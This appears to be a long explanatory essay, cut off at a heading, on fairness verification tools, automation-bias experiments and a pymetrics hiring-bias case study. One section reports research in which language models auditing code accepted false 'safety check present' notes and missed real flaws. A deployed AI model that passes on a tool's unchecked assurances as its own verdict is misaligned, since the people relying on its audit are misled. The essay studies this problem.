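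Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who lives in the east of a city and refuses everyone in the west, without using ethnicity as an input. In ethnic group X, 70% of people live in the east, and in group Y, 35% do. If 1,000 people from each group apply, and applicants are spread across the city like the rest of their group, the lender approves 700 from X and 350 from Y. The impact ratio is 350/700 = 0.5, well below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

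Fairify would correctly certify, almost immediately, that this model has no counterexamples. A counterexample would be two people in the same district who differ in ethnicity and get different decisions, but the model gives everyone in a district the same decision. For the same reason, Themis would correctly report a flip rate of zero, and BoxQTE would correctly report that none of the input space is unfair.

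*Fairness Testing* proves that the gap between two groups' approval rates is never larger than the share of inputs for which changing group flips the decision. Here that share is zero, but the theorem doesn't rule out the disparity, because it counts every possible input once, which puts half of each group in the east and half in the west. The disparity comes from where people actually live. The same paper discusses a real case from 2016, in which Amazon used software to choose which areas would get free same-day delivery. The software did not explicitly consider race, yet it left out minority neighbourhoods, in many cases when every neighbourhood around them had the service. After politicians and residents in three states objected, the company reversed course within days.

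VeriFair would catch the district rule if its population model included the 70% and 35% figures. If the model instead assigned people to districts without regard to ethnicity, both groups would have the same approval rate and the rule would pass.

The lender could also change what counts as similar. Biswas and Rajan ran "relaxed" queries, including one that treats two people as similar whatever their marital status. If the lender relaxes the district in the same way, the solver immediately finds a counterexample: an applicant from X in the east and an otherwise identical applicant from Y in the west. Any rule that relies on the district would fail that query. But it is the right query only if living in the west is not a good reason to refuse someone credit. If the rule used a record of unpaid loans instead of the district, with the same percentages, many people would accept it. People have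 to settle that disagreement before they run the solver.

### What a certificate depends on

A certificate depends on several choices, including the similarity definition and the input ranges. Fairify takes the ranges from the training data, so for the census networks, weekly working hours run from 1 to 100. The certificate therefore doesn't cover an unemployed applicant who enters 0. Ranges that are too wide can also produce violations among people who will never apply, so Fairify lets users restrict a query, for example to salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week.

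Someone also has to name the protected attributes. The decision tree that Themis tested had been trained to avoid gender discrimination but discriminated far more by race, which a check of gender alone would not have revealed. FairNNV currently handles one sensitive attribute at a time.

The verified model also has to be the one in use. In Fairify's main experiment, 48 of the 2,886 definite answers came only after the riskier kind of pruning, so strictly they apply only to the pruned networks. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying those networks in place of the original, and they measured no loss of accuracy. But each partition has its own pruned network, so the live system would have to send each applicant to the network for their partition. Retraining the model voids the certificate, and the certificate doesn't cover decisions where a loan officer overrides the model.

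Even if every choice is right, a check still leaves out other definitions of fairness, and some definitions conflict. Vidal and Ferry point to a well-known result that when groups repay at different rates, a lender generally can't give them equal error rates and also make an approval equally reliable for each. So a proof that a model meets one of these standards can be evidence that it fails the other.

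### What a narrow guarantee is good for

Developers of these tools have a good answer to much of this: testing has the same gaps and more. A random tester also needs a similarity definition, input ranges and a list of protected attributes, and it covers only the people it happens to generate. VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, the module's online documentation, argues that a proof holds for every input within its bounds, not only for the sampled ones. For the bank in the opening example, a complete certificate for sex, over ranges that include all its applicants, would cut the possible number of affected people from 600 a year to zero.

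The district rule needs a second check, but a lender that records ethnicity can do it in a minute by dividing one group's approval rate by the other's. This impact ratio would show that outcomes are unequal even though the certificate shows that ethnicity has no direct effect on the model's decisions.

VeriVITAL also reports that when researchers retrained several models with a standard method for reducing bias, the group measures improved on the test data, but the share of people the verifier could certify generally fell. The documentation suggests that the method had fixed the problem on the observed data but not elsewhere. Another explanation is that the two scores measure different things, since a model can equalise group rates by treating some matched individuals differently. Either way, a developer who looked only at the group measures would have missed the decline.

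Counterexamples are useful even to people who doubt the certificates. Biswas and Rajan quote a developer who wanted a tool that could produce a hundred examples of a problem, because examples make it easier to persuade colleagues to fix it. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that adds counterexamples to the training data, giving each the label of the person it was built from. The method can also run at decision time. A solver checks whether the applicant's counterpart of another race or sex would get a different answer, and if so, the system can change its decision so that both get the same one.

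Retraining a model on discriminatory examples reduces unfair treatment but doesn't eliminate it. Huang and colleagues examined a census network that other researchers had retrained in three different ways. The flip rate in random samples fell from 9.3% to between 1.0% and 2.6%, but PyFair still found a counterexample in each retrained version, after searches of four to seven hours.

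## Experiments on people and AI models that rely on an automated check

The bank's manager stopped reviewing files because an automated checker had found no problems. Psychologists have studied decisions like this since the 1990s, mostly in aviation and medicine. The most useful experiments compare how often people miss a problem when an automated aid has also missed it with how often people miss it when they have no aid.

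### An aid that fails to announce a problem

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a basic flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target and, at the same time, had to press the correct button whenever the plane passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and named the correct response. The experimenters told everyone that the map and gauges were always accurate, and warned the students with the aid that it could miss events or give wrong instructions.

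Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Skitka, in *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, gives these averages:

| Per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
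| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The first row shows omission errors. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, even though the gauge was on the screen and they knew it was accurate. According to the 1999 paper's abstract, people without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the group with the aid did better because the aid was usually right. An airline could reasonably want such an aid and still worry about its effect on pilots' attention.

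In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some were told to verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these remedies reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about omission and commission errors beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but didn't affect how many unannounced events they missed. One reason may be that a wrong instruction gives people something to check. The word "Verify" also appeared only when the aid gave an instruction.

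Professional pilots make commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a false engine-fire warning appeared. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

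### Cancers that the software did not mark

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied professionals who read mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The software in the study marks areas that may be abnormal to draw attention to features a reader might overlook. The reader still has to judge whether a feature looks like cancer.

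An earlier British trial had found that the software made no significant difference to readers' average performance. That trial included few cancers that the software had missed, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 new cases with many more. Half were cancers. The software had marked ten of these correctly, marked only the wrong places in eleven, and placed no marks at all on nine. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's output, and 19 other readers later saw the same cases without it. This is how often they made the right decision about whether to recall the patient for more tests:

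| Cases | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with correct marks | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy patients with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images, even to experienced readers who knew where to look. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

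Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the surprising results of the first. The readers with the software also recalled fewer healthy patients and fewer of the correctly marked cancers, so they may have been less willing to recall patients in general. But the gap between the groups was 9 percentage points for correctly marked cancers and 25 for unmarked ones, so that general reluctance probably explains only part of the effect.

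The readers also had some reason to trust an unmarked image. All twenty had taken part in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers, along with six to eleven unmarked healthy patients. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, so the absence of marks was weaker evidence of health, even though it looked the same. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. An employer who uses one fairness checker on two hiring tools could be misled in a similar way if the checker is much less able to detect unfairness in the second.

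Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations, and both could be true. Readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something suspicious and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The bank's manager made both mistakes, first by ending the file review and then by dismissing the refused woman's letter.

### Why people stop checking

An automated aid offers people a way to avoid the effort of checking. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure.

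The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so takes extra effort. That is right, but the people with the extra work also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The extra work made them less willing to object to any figure, right or wrong. A manager who doubts a clean fairness result faces far more work than typing in a number, since she may have to commission another audit and delay the launch.

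Another explanation is that people with several tasks pay less attention to whatever the automation appears to be handling, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue in their 2010 review of research on automation. The flight simulator experiment fits this explanation well, because the joystick task needed almost constant attention. The review also concludes that the problem affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. However, Skitka's training did reduce commission errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people relied too much on automation even when they had only one task. That suggests the difficulty of checking the output matters too.

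Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but the experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%, similar to the rate in earlier medical studies. Half of the estimates had a time limit. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger, and the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on it less.

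Beck and colleagues' results also suggest that people miss errors that are hard to check. Their participants caught 82% of figures with a mistake such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Many problems with fairness checks are of this last kind. A reader can easily see that a report covers the wrong year, but needs some understanding to notice that a checker flipped each applicant's sex and left an occupation that reveals the original one.

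People may also rely on a machine because they believe it is more accurate than they are. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics were more accurate overall despite rejecting more correct ones. This is only a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants had completed the survey about their attitudes. Skitka's results are harder to explain this way. The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They underrated the aid and still missed events it failed to announce, so people can rely on a machine too much without holding it in high regard.

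Finally, people may share responsibility with a machine as they would with a colleague. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. They answered after the session, so some may have been describing what they had just done. Still, responsibility for a fairness check can easily spread among people. A clean report may go from a software vendor to a consultant and then to a manager, and each may assume that one of the others looked closely.

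### When relying on a clean result is reasonable

Alberdi and colleagues object to calling all of this bias. If an aid rarely misses anything, spending less time on cases it hasn't flagged may be sensible, even though people will occasionally miss something as a result. The formula for updating on a clean result supports this when the check has high detection power.

Whether the trade is a good one depends on how much people relax. Let d be the check's detection power, h the chance that people working alone would find the problem, and s the chance that they find it after the check has found nothing. If people act on everything the check flags, then the check and the people together find the problem with probability

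d + (1 − d)s.

This is better than having no check only if it exceeds h, which requires d > (h − s)/(1 − s).

Suppose the bank's file reviewers would catch an unfair lending tool 50% of the time on their own, but only 20% of the time after seeing a clean result (s = 0.2). The check then needs a detection power of at least 0.3/0.8, or about 38%, for the bank to catch as many unfair tools as it would without the check. With a power of 95%, the bank catches 96% of unfair tools, and the reviewers' complacency hardly matters. With a power of 20%, it catches only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%, which is less than the reviewers would catch alone. If the manager ends the review, s is zero, and the check has to be at least as good as the reviewers it replaced.

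### A message that means "no opinion"

A tool can also decline to answer, as Fairify does when it returns "unknown". In principle, people should then decide as they would have without the tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients with breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and an AI scored each condition.

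The clinicians first handled three cases without the AI. In later cases, some saw all the AI's scores, including wrong ones. For others, the system withheld the wrong scores, along with a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. This second group had to confirm before starting that the message meant the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

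For the conditions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time when working alone, 41% when they saw the wrong scores, and 42% when the AI deferred to them. But unnecessary treatment returned to about its original level when the AI deferred. The deferral message therefore led to about as many missed treatments as the wrong scores did, although every clinician in that group had confirmed what it meant.

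Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent. The scores still on display may instead have drawn attention to the other conditions. The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and 2 among those who had, although the two groups also differed in age and profession. If managers react the same way, an "unknown" result from a fairness verifier may reassure them even when the tool displays it correctly.

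### People who reject good advice

People sometimes show algorithm aversion instead of overtrust, rejecting an automated recommendation in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the automation is more reliable. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, one table came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know an accounting rule, and only 21% of answers about it were right.

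In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and in a comparison group of 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants briefly saw an aircraft, decided whether it was friendly or hostile, and then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. They could then keep their first answer or switch.

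In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and rejected correct advice in 44.4%. For the public, the rates were 9.0% and 45.1%. By these figures, people were much more likely to trust the AI too little than too much.

The gap is probably smaller than that. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 such trials. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected it. The figures for wrong advice have a similar problem, because someone whose first answer was already wrong had no correct answer to abandon. Judging by how often people were right in the practice rounds, rejecting correct advice was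 probably still the more common error, but by a much smaller margin. The difference between the cadets and the public is more reliable, because the cadets were more accurate in the practice rounds and so had more correct answers to abandon, yet they still followed wrong advice less often.

The two groups also differed in how they used information about the adviser. Some participants learned that it had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that testing was still under way. The cadets switched almost twice as often for the well-tested adviser (8.5% against 4.6%), but the statement made practically no difference to the public (11.7% against 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain this, but they can't show it, and the public survey took place in 2022, three years before the cadets' survey. The public's result is discouraging for fairness reports, because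 a careful auditor would add this kind of information about how thoroughly a system was tested.

Expertise helps in other studies too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that suited their skills, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome, such as people guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. But experts can still show automation bias, as the mammogram readers and the pilots did.

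### Where each error is likely

Whether people follow automated advice seems to depend largely on whether they already have an answer of their own. Kahn and colleagues' participants had already committed to an answer and mostly kept it. In the flight simulator, the aid's instruction often came first, and students followed it 65% of the time even when a reliable gauge contradicted it. Commission errors are therefore most likely when an aid gives a definite instruction to someone who hasn't yet formed a view. Some designers try to prevent these errors by asking people to decide before they see the advice.

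Omission errors are most likely when the aid gives no signal and people would have to look for the problem themselves. In the flight simulator, they were less common than commission errors, but they were the ones that training did not reduce.

Beck and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even if it outperforms humans overall. They found no such effect in their own experiment. Participants whose first three figures were wrong trusted the later ones about as much as other participants did, but nobody had told them about the errors.

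A manager who reads a fairness report that lists no problems usually has no view of her own about whether the system is fair, and she probably won't find out if the report is wrong. Both conditions make her more likely to trust the report too much than too little. But managers may also distrust algorithms in general or worry about being sued, which could make them more careful.

### Language models that read a tool's notes

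AI models are increasingly the first to read a tool's output, which they then turn into a summary or verdict for a person. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how language models treat such output when looking for security flaws in code. They ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations from four vendors. The code came in pairs, a function with a known flaw and its repaired version.

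The models received notes from a program that analyses code without running it. A typical note concerned a safety check, such as a test that a number is within its permitted range. Some audits came with no notes, some with true notes, and some with false ones. Some false notes listed a missing safety check as present in the flawed function, which Liu and Gao call a false assurance. Others, called false alarms, listed the safety check in the repaired function as missing. In both cases the model was also given the code and could have found the mistake.

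True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, which could be chance. Compared with true notes about the same parts of the code, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by 11 points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and often increased it. A false alarm named a safety check that was supposedly missing, so the model searched for the check and found it. In their written answers, the models also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

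Models are hard to compare because one that already calls almost everything flawed can't be pushed much further in that direction. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved a model's verdicts towards what the note claimed. On seven new models, false assurances moved verdicts an average of 16 points more than false alarms did (95% confidence interval 10 to 24).

Unlike the language models, students in the flight simulator followed false instructions more often than they missed unannounced events. This may be because the students had only seconds to respond while steering with the other hand, whereas a language model auditing a short function has time to look for a named safety check.

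In a preliminary experiment by Liu and Gao, one model judged whether functions were safe. Working without notes, it judged both versions correctly in 10 of 30 pairs. With the analysis program's facts added, it got 11 pairs right. When the researchers presented the same facts as a checklist, the number fell to five or six, because the model called more functions safe once it had finished the list. The sample is tiny, but auditors who use fairness checklists might want to test whether people do this too.

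Instructions didn't reliably solve the problem. The best one reworded each assurance as a claim to verify, which raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code but didn't help on a new set. Skitka had a similar result with the word "Verify". Checking each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the model which notes had failed, worked better. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and didn't lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

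Liu and Gao studied only isolated functions written in the programming languages C and C++. An AI model that summarises a fairness report may behave differently, and it often has less evidence available. The code contained everything needed to expose a false note, but a report of "no disparity found" may come without the data or the model behind it. The AI model then couldn't check each claim separately and could only repeat it or flag it as unverified.

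### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested what managers, officials or other non-experts conclude from a negative fairness result. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people often failed to recognise gender bias in robots trained on human-labelled data, but that study concerns noticing bias directly. The closest evidence on how the public interprets a negative result comes from a trial of messages about COVID-19 tests.

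The existing experiments differ from a fairness decision in two ways that could matter. The students could look at a gauge and the mammogram readers could re-examine the image, but a manager with a one-page report has nothing comparable to consult. The participants also had little to gain from the aid being right, whereas a manager who has already paid for a hiring tool would like it to pass the check.

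Researchers could give two groups of managers a report that a lending tool passed a fairness check. The reports would be identical except that one says the checker tried 50 random pairs of applicants and the other says 50,000. By the rule of three, the first result is consistent with unequal treatment in up to about 6% of pairs, and the second with up to about 0.006%. If both groups approved the tool equally often, the managers would be ignoring how likely each check was to detect unfairness.

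## A hiring vendor whose pooled figures showed no adverse impact: pymetrics

Managers often don't see a fairness check and only hear from a vendor that its product passed one. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 156 employers screened applicants with software from pymetrics, a company that tested its models for bias before releasing them. Its researchers had found no racial gap large enough to prompt legal scrutiny, and outside auditors said the company had passed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications that the software screened in those years. The pooled applications showed no adverse impact, the US legal term for a substantially lower selection rate for one group. But about one in ten of the positions with enough data to test separately showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

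### How the software screens applicants

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. The software stores the results and reuses them if the same person applies to another pymetrics client within 330 days.

The company builds a model for each role a client is hiring for. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the process as of 2020. At least 50 of the client's successful employees in the role play the games, and the model learns what distinguishes them from a sample of past players. It then scores applicants by how closely their play resembles that of the successful employees. Applicants below a cutoff, typically the 50th percentile, are labelled "not recommended". On average, 42% of applications to a position received this label. The average position drew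 2,404 applications, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at the ones labelled "not recommended".

The models don't use race or sex as inputs, so a checker that flipped either one would find no counterexamples. The company instead tests group fairness before release by running each model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who have reported their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group. If any group's impact ratio is below 0.8, the model fails the four-fifths rule and the company looks for another model. If it can't find one that is both fair and accurate enough, it doesn't release a model.

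### The two early reassurances

The company's own researchers studied 60 models that had screened about 400,000 real candidates for 26 North American employers in 2019 and 2020. On average, the pass rate for Black candidates was 0.93 of the rate for White candidates, and the researchers concluded that models built to avoid adverse impact do avoid it. They had calculated this ratio for each model but published only averages, overall and by type of job, along with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten was below 0.8, a possible problem that the average didn't show.

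In the summer of 2020, the outside auditors, from Northeastern University, read the company's source code and the records of seven completed client projects, but they had the full data for only one. They confirmed that the code calculated the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models didn't use demographic data as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by feeding the software manipulated employee data, as a dishonest client might. Each time, the software either produced a model that passed or stopped without producing one.

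Pymetrics paid for the audit, but the auditors took reasonable steps to protect their independence. The money went to the university as a grant, and Pymetrics paid it in full before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavorable results and kept their tests secret from the company.

The bigger limitation was the audit's scope. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues write that they are "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", subject to several pages of exclusions and limitations. They had agreed not to examine combined groups such as Black women. They also didn't audit the company's annual tests of models already in use, so the audit covered how models performed on past players but not on the people who later applied.

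Even checking real outcomes for seven models would have given only weak evidence about the rest. If the auditors had picked seven positions at random and found no adverse impact in any, up to 35% of all positions could still have had it, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/7), the exact form of the rule of three). However, the auditors were confident mainly because of the code, which the company used for all its standard models.

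The company mentioned few of these limits when it described its fairness testing to the public. On a sales page, pymetrics called its games "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said that it corrects each algorithm for bias to comply with federal rules. Frida Polli of pymetrics told Axios, for *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, that the company had hired the Northeastern team to make sure its tests didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender. That fairly describes the audit's purpose, but a reader could easily think the auditors had looked at who got recommended.

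### Testing one position at a time

The pooled figures in the 2026 study are close to the company's own. The software recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, because the rule is meant to identify an employer that discriminates. Bommasani and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for each position with at least 30 applicants of known race.

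They counted a position as showing adverse impact if it met two conditions. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the difference in selection rates had to be statistically significant. For significance they used the standard test for two proportions:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level.

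Suppose a model recommends 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. With 30 applicants in each group, z is only 1.16, so the position isn't counted. The gap would reach significance only with about 86 applicants in each group. The test can therefore miss real gaps at positions with few applicants.

Running the test on hundreds of positions creates the opposite problem, because some will fail by chance. Bommasani and colleagues adjusted for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to at most 5% of the significant results on average. It ranks the positions from lowest to highest p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the true rates were equal. The p-value limit for the position in place k is 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests. The last position to meet its limit counts as significant, as does every position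 ranked before it. With 772 tests, the limit for the position ranked 100th is about 0.0065 instead of the usual 0.05.

These are the results for Black applicants in some of the larger job categories:

| Type of job | Positions tested | Average ratio | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 9 | 5 |
| Business and finance | 115 | 0.83 | 24 | 16 |
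| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.81 | 15 | 8 |
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 5 | 2 |
| All positions tested | 772 | 0.84 | 136 | 82 |

The average ratio is above 0.8 in every row, so someone who saw only the averages would find no problem in any of these categories. The 82 positions are 10.6% of those tested. The other 974 positions in the data had too little information for this comparison, so the study provides no evidence about them.

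The correction also doesn't show that the 54 positions it removed from the count are free of adverse impact. It suits a researcher who wants a reliable total across hundreds of positions. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, can choose which employers to investigate.

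### How many applicants this affected

Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, or 25.9% of all their applications. DirectEmployers (2026) explained that this is the share of their applications that went to positions with adverse impact, not the share of Black applicants who suffered discrimination. Many of those applications still got a recommendation. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the distinction correctly in Fortune, but the headline, which begins *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, describes "over 25% of Black applicants" as "tainted by bias". The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, also gives the figure as a share of applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of the 82 positions was higher, at 30.7%.

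The shortfall is a better measure of harm. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. That is 29% of their applications to these positions, so the average gap in selection rates was about 29 percentage points, and most of these cases were not borderline.

Asian applicants had a larger total shortfall, 29,320 applications, because far more of them applied. Adverse impact against them appeared at 47 of 883 positions, and those 47 received 14.7% of their applications.

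The results are worse for groups defined by both race and sex. About 44% of applications from Black women and 35% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Part of that increase comes from the method, because splitting each race by sex creates more groups and so tends to raise the highest selection rate, with which the other groups are compared. Still, the Northeastern auditors had agreed to leave these groups out.

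### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs.

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.2 |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.9 |

The pooled ratio of 0.9 passes the four-fifths rule, although job B's ratio is far below the threshold. The extra recommendations in job A don't help the people turned down for job B, who may be applying to another employer in another city.

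Pooling can even reverse the result if the groups tend to apply for different jobs. Suppose the software recommends 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants for job C, and 40% and 30% for job D. The ratio is 0.75 for both jobs, so both fail. Now suppose 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for job C and the other 20 for job D, while 20 of 100 White applicants apply for job C and the other 80 for job D. Across both jobs, the software recommends 54 Black applicants and 48 White applicants. The pooled figures make it appear to favour Black applicants, even though it recommends them at a lower rate for each job.

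Pooling can also show a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose job C recommended 80% of applicants from each group, job D recommended 40% from each, and Black applicants were more likely to choose job D. The pooled figures would then show a lower recommendation rate for Black applicants, even though each job treated both groups alike. So an auditor can't assume that pooling is just a less sensitive version of the right test.

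Something like the first example seems to have happened at pymetrics. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, described a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs, and said, "That's roughly the pattern we found" (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The published totals give this some support. The shortfall at the 82 positions equals about 7.4% of all applications from Black applicants, but the pooled gap between Black and White applicants is only 5.8 percentage points. Black applicants may have done better elsewhere or applied more often to positions with high pass rates. The comparison group may also explain some of the difference, since the most selected group at a position wasn't always White. Most of the positions tested had no gap large enough to count, which also diluted the pooled gap.

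### Why models that passed could fail later

According to the company, every model it released had passed the four-fifths test. Some failed later, likely in part because the test used past players from many countries and industries, while applicants for a particular job are a much narrower group. A model that produces similar results for Black and White players overall can produce a larger gap between them among, say, recent graduates applying to a bank.

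The search for a fair model may have added to the problem. The software tried many combinations of game features and used the bias group to judge which were fair. Choosing the best of many models on one group of people tends to make the chosen model look fairer than it is, because some models do well on that group by luck. A group of more than 10,000 people limits this effect but doesn't remove it. No published analysis compares each model's result on the bias group with its result on real applicants, so nobody outside the company can tell how much either cause contributed.

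The company knew that real applicants might differ. In an internal guide quoted by Wilson and colleagues, it instructed staff to calculate impact ratios separately for each combination of position and location and test them for significance. Bommasani and colleagues did nearly the same thing years later. Any results of the company's internal tests aren't public.

### Limits of the 2026 study, and the company's silence

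Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that their figures understate the total harm, because the figures leave out affected applicants of unknown race and positions with too little data. They are probably right about the number of affected applications, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differed from those who didn't.

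The US rule also fits some of the data imperfectly. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States (more than half gave no country), and the most common city was London. The newest applications date from 2022, so the study can't show how the current product performs. It also covers only one vendor's games, and résumé screening may work quite differently.

Adverse impact isn't always illegal either. An employer can defend a screening method by showing that it measures something the job requires, although it may still lose if an equally good method would have excluded fewer people. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well applicants would have done the work and couldn't tell whether a fairer model was available. A 2025 executive order has also put this area of discrimination law under review.

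Pymetrics would benefit most from a comparison with whatever its clients would have used instead. Its researchers have argued that traditional ability tests produce larger racial gaps, and the 2026 study doesn't contradict them. An experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. But that experiment compared equally qualified applicants, while the pymetrics study compared everyone who applied, so the 7% and 10.6% figures don't show which method is fairer.

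Lichtenberg reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The company deserves credit for sharing the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings. The agreement also allowed it to have the paper describe any attempts to fix problems, but the paper mentions none. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data. If that happens, vendors that receive little outside scrutiny could have cleaner public records than those that share their data.

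Testing each position or employer separately can also miss that the same people are being rejected by several employers. Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figure would be about 3%. Some employers shared the same model, so a person rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the other. But when the researchers simulated the results for 939 applicants across 495 models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them.

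### New York City's Local Law 144

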